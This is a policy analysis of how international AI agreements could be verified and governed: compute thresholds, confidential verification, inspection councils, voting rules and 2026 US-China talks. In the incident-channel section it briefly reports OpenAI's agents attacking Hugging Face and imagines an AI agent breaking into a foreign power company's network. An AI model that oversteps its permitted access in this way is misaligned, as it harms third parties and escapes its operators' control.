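Changes to the hardware can make managed access more useful. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the rest of the building. The slow link could carry text into and out of a finished model, but not the large updates that chips exchange when they train one together. Inspectors would check the cables and watch for changes, without needing to see any code. An intelligence agency could then use a model on secret documents while outsiders had some assurance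 that it was not training a new one. A single group would need over 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The method would become less effective if developers learned to train large models with much less communication between chips.

### Reporting only the result

Harack and colleagues go further and propose a system that would let a state prove what its chips did without showing anyone the work. In the ideal version, which they call *verifiable confidential computing*, the host keeps its computations secret but can later prove exactly and completely what they were. No existing system does this, but they describe a way to approximate it.

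The method relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but the owner can't later pass off a different file as the original, because its string would not match.

Suppose Alder has to show that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. The system would work in roughly these steps:

1. Alder and the inspectorate examine the hardware in Alder's data centre, install sensors that detect tampering, and control every route by which data can enter or leave.
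2. As the chips work, the equipment produces commitments to the code, the training data and the results. The inspectorate receives the commitments but not the files.
3. Alder later sends the encrypted files to a second data centre on neutral territory. Both sides have checked this one too and continue to monitor it.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, then run a test that works out how much compute the run used.
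5. Alder and the inspectorate receive the result. The neutral data centre deletes the files.

The neutral site needs a host that neither side distrusts, such as a third state or an international institution. Each side might keep the right to wipe the machines if the agreement collapsed or somebody attacked the building. Both would also have to approve the testing software, because a rigged test could leak Alder's secrets along with the result. But the inspectorate may want to keep parts of a test secret so that Alder cannot prepare for it. Harack and colleagues suggest a second layer of tests to check what the hidden parts do, but leave open whether this can fully solve the problem.

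Commitments could come from security features that some AI chips already have. But these chips are extremely complex and their designs are trade secrets, so China might never trust the reports from an Nvidia chip, and the United States might never trust those from a Huawei chip. The alternative is to put simpler devices on the network cables between groups of chips. Engineers from both sides could jointly build these using older manufacturing technology. They could also add the devices to existing data centres, although nobody knows yet how difficult or expensive that would be on a large scale.

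The method still couldn't verify some rules. A computer has to be able to test the rule, so "no more than 10²⁵ FLOP" is much easier to verify than "for defensive purposes only". The method also can't fully account for a model that uses the internet while it works, because data can then enter and leave through outside tools. This is a serious gap because AI agents now do much of their work online.

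If an automated test gave an unclear answer, human assessors could look at selected files inside the neutral site and send out a single judgment, compliant or not. But they would remember what they saw, and their memories can't be wiped afterwards like a computer's. Harack and colleagues mention that assessors might have to live in isolation for years, an extreme measure they consider mostly unworkable.

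For armed forces that won't disclose where their chips are, they suggest putting data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container at a shared facility, and the armed forces could then move it anywhere. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it and that its chips were being used within the rules. A rival might still locate it by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when the sensors reacted. They call the proposal "highly speculative".

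### What is ready

Harack and colleagues estimate that in about a year, a crash programme might produce a politically workable system for verifying rules on AI at a few important data centres. A more robust system covering more compute would take one to three years of intense work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

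The neutral data centre is the most doubtful part. Construction could begin at once, but some of its security problems had no known publicly available solution. The centre would hold the secrets of several states, and no civilian AI data centre was thought able to withstand a sustained attack by a capable state.

Less ambitious methods need no new technology. Besides chip counts and cameras, states could use whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, which Baker and colleagues expect to need relatively little preparation. How well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around methods that rely on the chips, or on devices attached to them, until research has advanced substantially.

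An agreement signed soon would therefore have to protect secret work mainly with exclusions and managed access. It could set a date for replacing them, but frontier states might be reluctant to give up a working exclusion for a system that nobody had tested against a hostile government.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Better technology will not necessarily resolve the conflict. Harack and colleagues argue that investment in verification can make new agreements possible, but Daley warns that progress in monitoring can also have the opposite effect.

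His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor training runs above a set size. Suppose each reports only the total hours its chips worked each week. Analysts could combine those figures with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and supply records to estimate when a new model was due. Better AI would improve their estimates, including those based on reports filed years earlier. The inspected state therefore has to consider what a rival might learn from its data in future as well as today.

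A state that fears espionage may respond by reporting less. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more secrets, which revives the fear of espionage. Daley argues that a technically stronger monitor can "narrow the space for agreement" in this way.

Better monitoring can do harm in this way, but it won't necessarily. The host becomes more cautious if a new tool extracts more secrets from the same report, but should become less cautious if the tool can be used to check compliance with less data, at least if the host believes it works.

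As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*. Because a promise to ignore irrelevant secrets would not be enough, it must be technically possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

Even a yes-or-no system can fail this test if inspectors may ask unlimited questions. One answer might show that a run was below 10²⁵ FLOP, but ten well-chosen answers about different sizes could place it in one of 1,024 ranges, which is close to disclosing the figure. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance, limit how often inspectors could ask them, and test what a rival could learn by combining the answers with other information. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that it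 "remains conjecture" whether the same is possible across a whole system that a hostile state is trying to defeat.

Delaying the tests is another way to protect secrets. Alder could hand over commitments immediately and let the neutral data centre test the files a year later, when they would be less sensitive. But by then a forbidden model might already have been copied many times, and the inspectorate would learn of the violation too late to stop it.

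Filterability also cannot restrict what an intelligence agency infers from its own sources. It does not help with undeclared clusters either, because the neutral data centre would have no commitments to test. States would still need satellites, chip records, informants and challenge inspections to look for those clusters, and these methods are the most likely to expose unrelated secrets.

No technical advance can settle how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The two countries never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Negotiators on AI could reach a similar compromise, with inspections of commercial data centres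 and no limits on military ones.

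## Should the most inspected states have more say?

A frontier state might bargain over influence as well as secrecy before it admits inspectors. If most inspections take place at its data centres, it could ask for more control over the thresholds, the budget and the inspectors' methods.

Alder has a fair claim to a large say in the rules, because its companies would be hurt most by a badly written one. It has a much weaker claim to vote on whether inspectors may enter a suspicious building in Alder, because that vote would be most useful to a government with something to hide.

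### Seats for the most capable states

Several international bodies favour states with a large stake in the activity they oversee.

| Council | States it favours |
|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | The members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" |
| Executive Council of the Chemical Weapons Convention | In each region, those with "the most significant national chemical industry" |
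| Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization | "States of chief importance in air transport" |
| Council of the International Maritime Organization | States with "the largest interest in providing international shipping services" |

Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board each year picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology to sit on the next board. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the board adds the most advanced member from that region. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 13 board members chosen this way and 22 elected by the General Conference, where every IAEA member has a vote.

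Each of the 35 board members has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. The United States can count on a seat but cannot block a decision alone.

The IAEA statute does not require a state to accept inspection in return for a board seat. The five nuclear-weapon states all hold seats reserved for advanced members, although the NPT obliges none of them to admit inspectors. Germany must open all its peaceful nuclear material to inspection, and its vote counts the same as theirs. The IAEA is thus a precedent for giving influence to capable states, but not for giving it in exchange for inspection.

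The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to such an exchange. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats on its Executive Council go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Those states tend to have the most plants above the inspection thresholds. The states that receive many inspectors therefore also help to oversee the inspectors, though no council member has a veto.

### What states said about reserved seats in 1956

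The IAEA's founders argued over many of the same points. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the dispute through the agency's archives. An early American draft proposed a board of 16, with ten seats for the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical help. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, wanted seats for producers "as a right accruing to them as producers", arguing that the agency could not exist without their contributions.

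Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and Burma warned of a monopoly. India's delegate went further and predicted a colonial situation "as bad or worse" than any before it. Egypt made the more practical objection that countries claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it.

An AI agreement could meet Egypt's objection better than the IAEA's founders could. Inspectors would already be counting chips, so the agreement could award seats by verified capacity. If it counted only chips that inspectors had seen, a state would lose influence by keeping sites closed. If Alder excluded 500,000 of its 2 million H100-equivalents from inspection as military, its count would drop to 1.5 million.

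Giving the most inspected states more say might also make declarations more honest. States tempted to hide chips from inspectors would also be tempted to exaggerate how many they have to gain influence, although the two incentives would cancel out only by luck.

Reserved seats can be hard to change once states have them. In 1974 the IAEA statute reserved board seats for the nine most advanced members, according to the text in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). An amendment adopted in 1984 raised the number to ten, which made room for China, but it took six years to enter into force. Members agreed on a larger board in 1999, and Mayhew reports that this amendment was still not in force in 2026, though the agency's membership had kept growing. An AI council with reserved seats might similarly reflect where chips were located when it was founded, long after they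 had moved.

### The two-member council

The 2025 MIRI draft gives its initial Executive Council members, the United States and China, far more power than any IAEA board member has. The council sets overall policy, adopts the budget, and can appoint and recall the head of the technical body. The two members pay for the regular budget themselves and decide how to divide the cost.

Other parties would therefore get an inspectorate without paying its regular costs, which would suit Cedar. But the inspectorate would depend financially on the two governments it most needed to check. All "proactive" decisions require consensus, so either member could hold up the budget. At the IAEA, a two-thirds majority of the board recommends the budget to the General Conference for approval, and no single state can hold it up.

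The consensus rule also lets either member block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because Article X does not require a council member to recuse itself when the suspected site is its own. The technical body would keep pre-agreed lists of inspectors, which should make it harder for a state to reject a whole team at the last minute.

The power to block extends beyond undeclared sites. Each council member may veto decisions of the technical body, and the draft makes no exception for decisions about that member. If the body decided that it could no longer verify what a Chinese data centre was doing and ordered the chips turned off, China could apparently veto the order. The United States could do the same if the body paused an American training run because the model was showing worrying abilities.

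The council also rules on violations. Any party can raise a concern about another, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the council can find a violation, demand that the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft does not define "proactive", but finding a violation would presumably need consensus, which would let the accused member block it.

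China could veto an inspection of a suspected data centre on its territory, but the United States would not need a vote to attack the building if it had credible evidence and considered force necessary. The United States could presumably also block a later finding against itself. A veto over inspections might therefore leave the two powers with more dangerous ways of resolving their suspicions.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer states must consent, and that no agreement would work without the United States and China. They leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation and suggest that states with power or leverage over AI development might join. The council may also invite other parties into its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

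Enlarging a council that works by consensus would make it more representative but also add vetoes. If each member had a 90% chance of approving a given inspection, independently of the others, a council of two would approve it 81% of the time, a council of five 59%, and a council of 15 21%. Real governments don't decide independently, but the chance of agreement would still tend to fall as the council grew.

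The council can also amend the agreement for everyone. Other parties may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect once the council members agree. If Birch disliked a new rule, the only sure way to avoid it would be to withdraw and give up its AI chips. The IAEA has the opposite problem, because its members can wait decades for an agreed change to take effect. An AI agreement needs a procedure between these two, such as quick decisions on technical details and wider consent for new duties.

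American and Russian experience with nuclear arms treaties gives some support to requiring consensus between two rivals. The START treaties set up commissions in which both sides had to agree, and Wasil and colleagues report that diplomacy and the commission resolved the disputes under START I. But according to the US State Department, as of January 2023 Russia had not met for a session of New START's commission since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Consensus worked while both governments wanted the treaty to work, but it gave neither a way to proceed when the other stopped cooperating.

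### Whose inspectors?

A state can have influence through the inspectors as well as through the council. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government chose its own inspectors and could judge the evidence for itself.

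*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 to see how common such arrangements are. It uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that distinguishes inspections that states carry out on each other from those carried out by a new organisation or an existing one.

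In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an institution in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of organising hundreds of mutual inspections. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

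The MIRI draft doesn't fit this pattern well because it is meant for every state in the world but relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors, as a bilateral treaty would. An Alder inspector in Birch would represent a foreign power with commercial interests there, whereas the other frontier state, if inspected by Alder, would at least have equal rights to inspect Alder in return.

The data are only modest evidence for an international inspectorate. The multilateral figure is below half, so such inspectorates are common but not standard. A treaty with several mechanisms counts several times, and the percentages don't measure which inspectors caught more violations. The analysis came from a two-day research event in April 2026, and one finding needs checking. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with satellites and other national monitoring are in bilateral treaties,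 but Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

Frontier states can also argue that they should supply the inspectors because their companies employ the people who understand the machines. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They estimate that senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An international inspectorate paying normal public salaries would struggle to recruit these engineers.

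A shortage of experts doesn't justify letting the United States approve a training run in Brazil, because the inspectorate could borrow staff or pay more. Alder could lend engineers who answered to the inspectorate while they worked there, and the agreement could bar them from cases involving Alder or its main competitors.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

A fair voting rule does not help if no government dares to ask for an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections "historically go uninvoked when a violator has a great-power patron". They therefore propose that unusual compute data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

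The proposed system would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, as well as data volunteered by operators. Inspectors would visit a site when the data looked wrong or a party asked, and would visit the largest sites routinely. If a site in Birch drew far more power than its declared chips needed, the discrepancy would trigger a visit. Cedar would not have to accuse Birch, and Alder would not have to decide whether to protect Birch.

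False alarms would be a serious problem. If the system checked 500 sites every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would trigger 260 needless inspections a year. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would leave 26, which an inspectorate could probably manage. But a less sensitive system would miss more violations, and a state that knew the threshold could keep its power use just below it.

Automatic triggers would also make states argue earlier, while the system was being designed. They would have to choose the data, set the alarm level and decide what happens when a state stops sending information. If Alder could veto those choices, it could use the veto to get a system that never flagged it. The agreement would therefore have to set the main rules before anyone knew which state would trigger an inspection, and treat missing data as a reason to visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave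 the calibration to future work.

With an automatic trigger, no state has to accuse another to start an inspection, but the host would still have to let inspectors in. A government willing to defy the agreement could refuse an automatic inspection as easily as a requested one.

### How different voting rules would work

Suppose Cedar suspects that Alder is hiding a data centre and asks for an inspection. In a separate dispute, Alder wants to lower the threshold so that routine inspections cover Cedar's 200 H100-equivalents. If the three states were the only parties, the outcomes would depend on the voting rule as follows.

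| Rule | Who can approve the inspection of Alder? | Who can approve the lower threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent seat for Alder alone | Alder | Alder |
| Seats for states above 50,000 H100-equivalents, with majority voting | Alder and Birch together | Alder and Birch together |
| Double majority of states and compute | Alder with either of the others | Alder with either of the others |
| One vote each, with accuser and accused standing aside | Birch | Any two of the three |

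Permanent seats are the simplest option to arrange, and they may persuade a frontier state to join. But they are also the hardest to remove, so they would protect that state's influence even after it had fallen behind.

A formula could admit Birch to the council, and would remove Alder if its chip holdings fell far enough. But it would not stop Alder from judging itself, because a majority of two members requires both votes. Alder might also have some control over Birch's vote, because an Alder company leases most of Birch's chips.

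A double majority requires support from most states and from states with most of the compute. Neither Alder alone nor Cedar and Birch together could impose a rule on the other side. This is reasonable for general rules, but it gives Alder a veto over inspections of itself, because Alder has 95% of the three states' compute.

With real figures, the same rule would favour the United States over China. The United States, with 72% of the world's AI compute, could block any measure alone, but China, with 10%, could not. Drafters could limit each state's weight to 20 points. The total would then be 48 points, and a measure would need more than 24 to pass. China and the other states would have 28 points, so they could outvote the United States if they all agreed. The United States could pass a measure with the support of China or a few of the larger non-frontier states.

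The Montreal Protocol has used two kinds of double majority. Under its 1987 text, two-thirds of the parties could tighten the limits on ozone-damaging chemicals if together they accounted for at least half of total consumption. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries. Separate majorities would work badly for AI if the frontier group had only two members, because a majority of that group would require both, and each would again have a veto.

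Recusal, under which an interested state gives up its vote, prevents states from judging their own cases. In the three-state example, it leaves the decision to Birch, whose data-centre business depends on Alder. A larger council would reduce the effect of one dependent member, though a great power might have several allies there. A majority can still outvote a state's allies. In 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights for using chemical weapons, despite Russian opposition.

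However, a majority would not settle enforcement. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA can report a violation but must leave sanctions to the UN Security Council and its members. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France all have vetoes there.

The chemical convention combines recusal with a presumption in favour of inspection. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council decides within 12 hours that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on this convention but reverses the presumption, so that one vote can stop a visit.

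Recusal alone would not be enough while the MIRI council had only two members. If China had to stand aside, the United States alone would decide whether inspectors entered a Chinese site, and neither government is likely to accept that kind of arrangement without some limit. The chemical convention's presumption that an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it would be easier to adapt. Both members would have to vote against an inspection to stop it, so neither could block an inspection of its own sites alone, and the draft's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year would limit harassment. Cedar would still have no remedy if the two governments agreed to protect each other.

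## Would the frontier powers bind themselves?

Whether an agreement names states or sets a threshold, it can verify frontier training only if the United States and China open their data centres to inspectors. Neither has offered to. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI accidents, but Washington has repeatedly rejected international control of the technology, and Beijing has proposed several international arrangements without offering any of its sites for inspection.

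### What a leader would gain

Daley works through an agreement between the two that he calls "deliberately demanding". Each would have to declare any training run above a set size before starting it and let the other monitor it, but the run could be any size. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories, and could ask for managed access to a site if the figures didn't match.

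In return, each side would get warning of the other's progress. A government that can't see what its rival is training may start an expensive crash programme in response to a model that doesn't exist, or learn about a real one too late. Daley thinks warning could appeal to both sides if they expect development to continue, if neither believes a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and if avoiding an emergency mobilisation is worth more to them than secrecy.

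The bargain is much less attractive to a state that expects to stay ahead. Suppose Alder thinks there is a probability p that its lead will become permanent. If the lead doesn't last, warning about its rival is worth W to Alder. If it does, having given the rival warning costs Alder M, because the rival had time to respond. Inspection also costs S in lost secrets in either case. Alder gains from joining if

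(1 − p) × W > p × M + S.

With W at 10, M at 50 and S at 1, Alder should join only if it thinks the chance of a permanent lead is below 15%. If M were 20, the limit would be 30%. The state behind would gain M instead of losing it, so on these numbers it should always join. The values are invented, but they show why a leader and a follower could disagree about whether to join even if they trusted the inspectors equally. A follower that expected to overtake the leader would have the same reasons to stay out.

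American officials place a high value on their lead in AI. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the US side in the AI talks with China, said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). In November he argued that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and said China was probably many years behind in chips (The Straits Times). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up (VOA). If Bessent and McGuire are right about what each side believes, neither government has much reason to settle for equal warning.

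Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that Trump's belief that America leads in AI gives him more room to approve talks. But Chan also called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Warning also has to arrive in time. Colossus 2, the largest American site in Epoch AI's survey, could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days at 40% utilisation, and ten times as much in 20 days. A chip register that each state updates every 90 days, as in the 2025 MIRI draft, might not reveal either run until long after it ended. Daley points out that learning about a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants records that monitors can check during training, a fast procedure for challenges,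 and consequences agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

### Why arms control is rare

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why rivals sign so few arms control agreements. Each state needs to see enough of the other's activity to judge whether the other is complying, but this access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure the inspecting state and still be tolerable to the inspected one.

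Suppose counting Alder's chips would give its rival a 50% chance of detecting a forbidden run, and continuous logs would give it an 80% chance. If the rival insists on at least 70% and Alder refuses to share logs, they can't reach a deal, even if both would prefer a verified limit to a race. Daley adds that the problem is worst where a state can't monitor its rival from outside and forbidden work can take place in the same building as permitted work. Both conditions hold for AI data centres.

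The test-ban talks of 1963 show how hard it is to turn such a judgment into a number. They stalled with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States asking for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. Suppose one of 70 such tremors in a year was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 4% chance of finding it with three visits and a 10% chance with seven. If ten of the 70 were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 37% with three visits and 68% with seven.

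Seven visits are better than three, but a government can't determine from the arithmetic whether 68% is enough. Three visits might deter a leader who greatly feared exposure, and seven might still not satisfy a senator who thought a single missed test would be disastrous. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on five visits might not have produced a complete ban.

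Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a complete test ban used technical doubt to argue against it. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state caught doing it. Both sides had technical evidence, but the evidence didn't determine how much risk to accept.

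An AI agreement invites the same dispute. The parties would have to decide how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Joint experiments could at least narrow the disagreement. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

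### Which trigger would suit two rivals?

Naming the two states makes reciprocity simple. The agreement can promise each side the same number of visits, and neither has to admit inspectors until the other does. But each would accept a burden that other states escaped, and would worry that one of them might overtake it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of missiles for the United States and the Soviet Union, and later for Russia, but China was free to build them and did. When the first Trump administration left the treaty in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian violations, but Trump had also complained that China was not bound. The same could happen more quickly with AI, since Scher and colleagues estimated that if America and China both paused, the next developer would need only a couple of years to catch up.

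An activity trigger would deal with this by covering Birch as soon as it built a large enough cluster. Both leaders could tell critics at home that they had not restricted themselves while leaving others free to catch up. They would also have good reason to help enforce the rule against newcomers. Daley treats his two-state agreement as a simplification and says a real one would need the cooperation of other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a training run.

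But an activity trigger might divide inspections very unequally between the United States and China. If visits were proportional to computing power, the United States would receive about seven for each one in China, and American opponents of the agreement would quote that figure. Chinese officials might object that a low threshold revealed how far behind they were. A per-site threshold that rose with the size of the largest American sites could leave every Chinese site exempt. Equal quotas of visits would make the agreement easier to sell in Washington, but inspectors would then check a much smaller share of American computing power.

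### What the two governments have said

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Trump proposed a verification system that would use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. It would not have subjected AI development to checks. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

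The American position had changed little a year later. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that AI was now "super intelligence". After that month's summit with Xi, Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

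Trump has been broader still, saying that the United States opposes "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen in November he called it "almost completely good", but added that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

Kratsios objects to international bodies, so his position might leave room for a treaty under which American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's countries, as American and Soviet inspectors once did. Trump's statement goes further, because a limit on training would "control" AI no matter who enforced it. An agreement that provided only warning, like Daley's, would be easier to reconcile with both positions, though Trump has not proposed one.

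China has been much more willing to discuss international rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported an international institution within the UN framework and asked states to respect one another's sovereignty. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

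Before the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out more detailed Chinese aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, and to set rules on which incidents a state must report, how soon, and with what information. It also called for consequences for failing to report, and for including more countries in the discussion. These rules would be stricter than anything the two governments have announced, but they concern only reporting. Neither this agenda nor the earlier Chinese proposals offer foreign inspectors access to a Chinese data centre.

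The US and Chinese governments have stated preferences that favour different designs. The Trump administration might find a bilateral duty on two named states easier to accept, because no global body would have to run it. China's support for the UN and for wider participation fits better with a rule for every state. However, a government can easily support universal rules while nobody is proposing to inspect it.

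### The dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. China's Commerce Ministry said it was the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade talks. At the White House summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

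The White House said the purpose of the dialogue was to exchange "views on risks and benefits", but did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel could be useful if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing might take this for an attack, and a quick message from Washington could help prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that for this to work, both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government alerts the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that news of any incident involving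 nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

An incident channel imposes no inspection duty. The state that sends a message decides what to include, and the receiving state gains no right to enter a building, read logs or count chips. The channel also has no compute threshold, so a state could complete a training run of any size without sending a message if nothing visibly went wrong.

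Even an honest government can report only what it knows. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but the company did not establish its agents' likely role until 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A similar delay in an incident between two nuclear powers could make the channel useless when they most needed it.

Before the November summit, Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say in his speech whether the channel was operating. VOA reported that no written statement released after the Shenzhen summit on 19 November included the two leaders' understanding on military AI. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips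 took effect the same day, according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

United Daily News (2026) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next formal round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have confirmed that the round took place or published a result from it.

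Observers disagree about where the talks are heading. McGuire thought that September's limited results might be close to the most the two countries' relations allow. Yuyuan Tantian reported that people involved in the talks were more optimistic than a few months earlier. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, told bdnews24 that the summits had served Xi's goal of dragging things out and continuing to talk. A government with that goal could attend many rounds of talks without discussing inspectors.

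Washington could offer chip exports in return for inspections, but they may not be enough. Bessent reported that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip China may buy under licence, because they are building up their own supply. China would presumably want access to better chips, which the November rule made harder to get.

### What the companies have offered

Some American company leaders have asked for more restraint than their government has. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario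 is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

Evaluators inside a company could learn much of what an inspector would need, including how large a training run is and whether the company's records match the chips it has. They might also show companies that outsiders can do this work without stealing a model. But the companies let them in voluntarily, and no government has given China the right to see their findings. China would have little reason to slow its own developers on the word of American evaluators.

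Trump rejected AI guardrails soon after Amodei's essay appeared, writing that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026). Bessent said AI laboratories were responsible for their own agents and could slow down whenever they liked, Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. But a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to the others.

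On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord has no Chinese signatory and gives foreign governments no inspection rights.

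### Obstacles at home

A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty, so 34 could defeat it if all 100 voted. In 1999 the Senate voted 51–48 against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States and China had both signed in 1996. Neither has ratified it, and it can't enter into force without them. An AI agreement that needed both countries could stall in the same way, with each government waiting for the other.

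Even an agreement that leaves most decisions to the host can take years to enter into force. The Additional Protocol between the United States and the IAEA lets the United States exclude any activity it considers important to national security. The United States signed it in 1998, the Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and the protocol entered into force in 2009. An AI threshold would need several revisions in that time.

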